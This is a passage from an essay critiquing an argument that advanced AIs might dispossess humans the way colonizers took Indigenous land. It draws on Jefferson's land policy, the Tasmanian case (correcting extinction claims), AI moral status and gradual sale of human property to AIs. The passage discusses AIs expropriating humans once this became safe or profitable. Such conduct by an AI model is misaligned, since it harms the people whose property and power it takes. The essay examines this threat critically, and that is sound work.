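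Jefferson's plan isn't very reassuring either. By Assadi's account, it would have left Indians with perhaps a tenth of their land, and the United States would have got the rest through what he calls a "semi-coerced sale". When Filan asked about this, Assadi said the plan was economically rational but that he wasn't calling it just. An AI that followed a similar plan could leave people with perhaps a tenth of what they own now.

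His other main case is Tasmania, which he considers the clearest example of a worthwhile total expropriation. He says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with, and that they are now "basically extinct". Historians have shown both claims are wrong.

In *Fate of a Free People* (1995), Henry Reynolds describes a guerrilla war in the 1820s that badly frightened the colonists. In 1830 the governor, George Arthur, sent more than 2,000 men across the settled districts in a long line, but they captured only two people. His agent George Augustus Robinson had more success by negotiating. At the end of 1831, the last people fighting in those districts agreed to stop, and the government moved them to Flinders Island, where disease killed most of the exiles. In 1846 some survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, writing that they had not been taken prisoner but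 had given up their country to Arthur after defending themselves. Reynolds sees the petition as evidence of an agreement that the government failed to honour.

Lyndall Ryan's *Tasmanian Aborigines* (2012) follows the survivors and their descendants to the present, including the families of Aboriginal women and sealers on the Bass Strait islands. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Assadi mentions the sealers' descendants but doubts many other people's claims to Aboriginal ancestry. Some of those claims are disputed, but a people isn't extinct just because its descendants also have other ancestors.

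The correction makes the Tasmanian case more worrying for Assadi's argument. The Tasmanians did negotiate, but once they stopped fighting, the colonists had little to lose by breaking their promises. Assadi could reply that the two peoples had never shared a property system, but his argument still concerns only what AIs would find profitable. If robbing people became safe, the argument would give AIs no reason to refrain, even though people's claim to their property would be just as good.

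### How AIs differ from colonizers

Humans could decline to build AI systems that would compete with them for the planet, whereas the people whom colonizers displaced had no control over whether the colonizers existed. AI developers are a tiny part of humanity, so even if it would be odd to invite settlers and then complain that they came, most people have not issued that invitation. Building AIs might also create duties towards them, as having a child does. Parents owe a child food and schooling, but they don't have to move out of their house because the child would make better use of it.

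AIs may also lack moral status, in which case nothing anyone does to them would matter for their own sake. Vitoria would ask whether they can be wronged. If they can't, they have no more claim to a valley than a plough has, and any claim made on their behalf is their owner's. If they can, his argument would protect whatever they came to own, even from people who found them strange or stupid. Carlsmith is unusually open to respecting sophisticated AIs that aren't conscious, partly because he doubts that our idea of consciousness is clear enough to matter so much morally.

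Replacement could also happen without force. One of the essay's commenters imagined people coming to admire a wise and compassionate AI and choosing to leave it behind as their descendant instead of having children. If everyone did this freely and understood well what they were doing, humanity would end without anyone taking anything from it. Some people would still think this a terrible loss, but they would need a different objection from the one they have to conquest.

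A gradual change can be less voluntary than it looks. Suppose people live off their property and sell 2 per cent of what remains each year to richer AIs. They will own about 36 per cent of it after fifty years and 13 per cent after a century. Each sale might be fair, but nobody agreed to the total. Jefferson hoped debt would lead Indians to give up their land in much the same way. The tribes of Waikato chose a king partly to stop such sales, and people could similarly decide together to limit what they sell to AIs.

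For now, companies do the taking, and critics already compare it to colonization. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that technology firms treat the data of people's lives as free for anyone to collect, much as colonizers treated inhabited land under terra nullius. AI firms reply that training on publicly available material is fair use, an American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and that the public benefits from the results. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The comparison with land is imperfect, because an author still has her novel after a company copies it, while a family can't plant a field that a settler has fenced. It fits better when the author then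 loses customers to the model. Public benefit counts under fair use, but courts decide how much, not the company that expects to profit.
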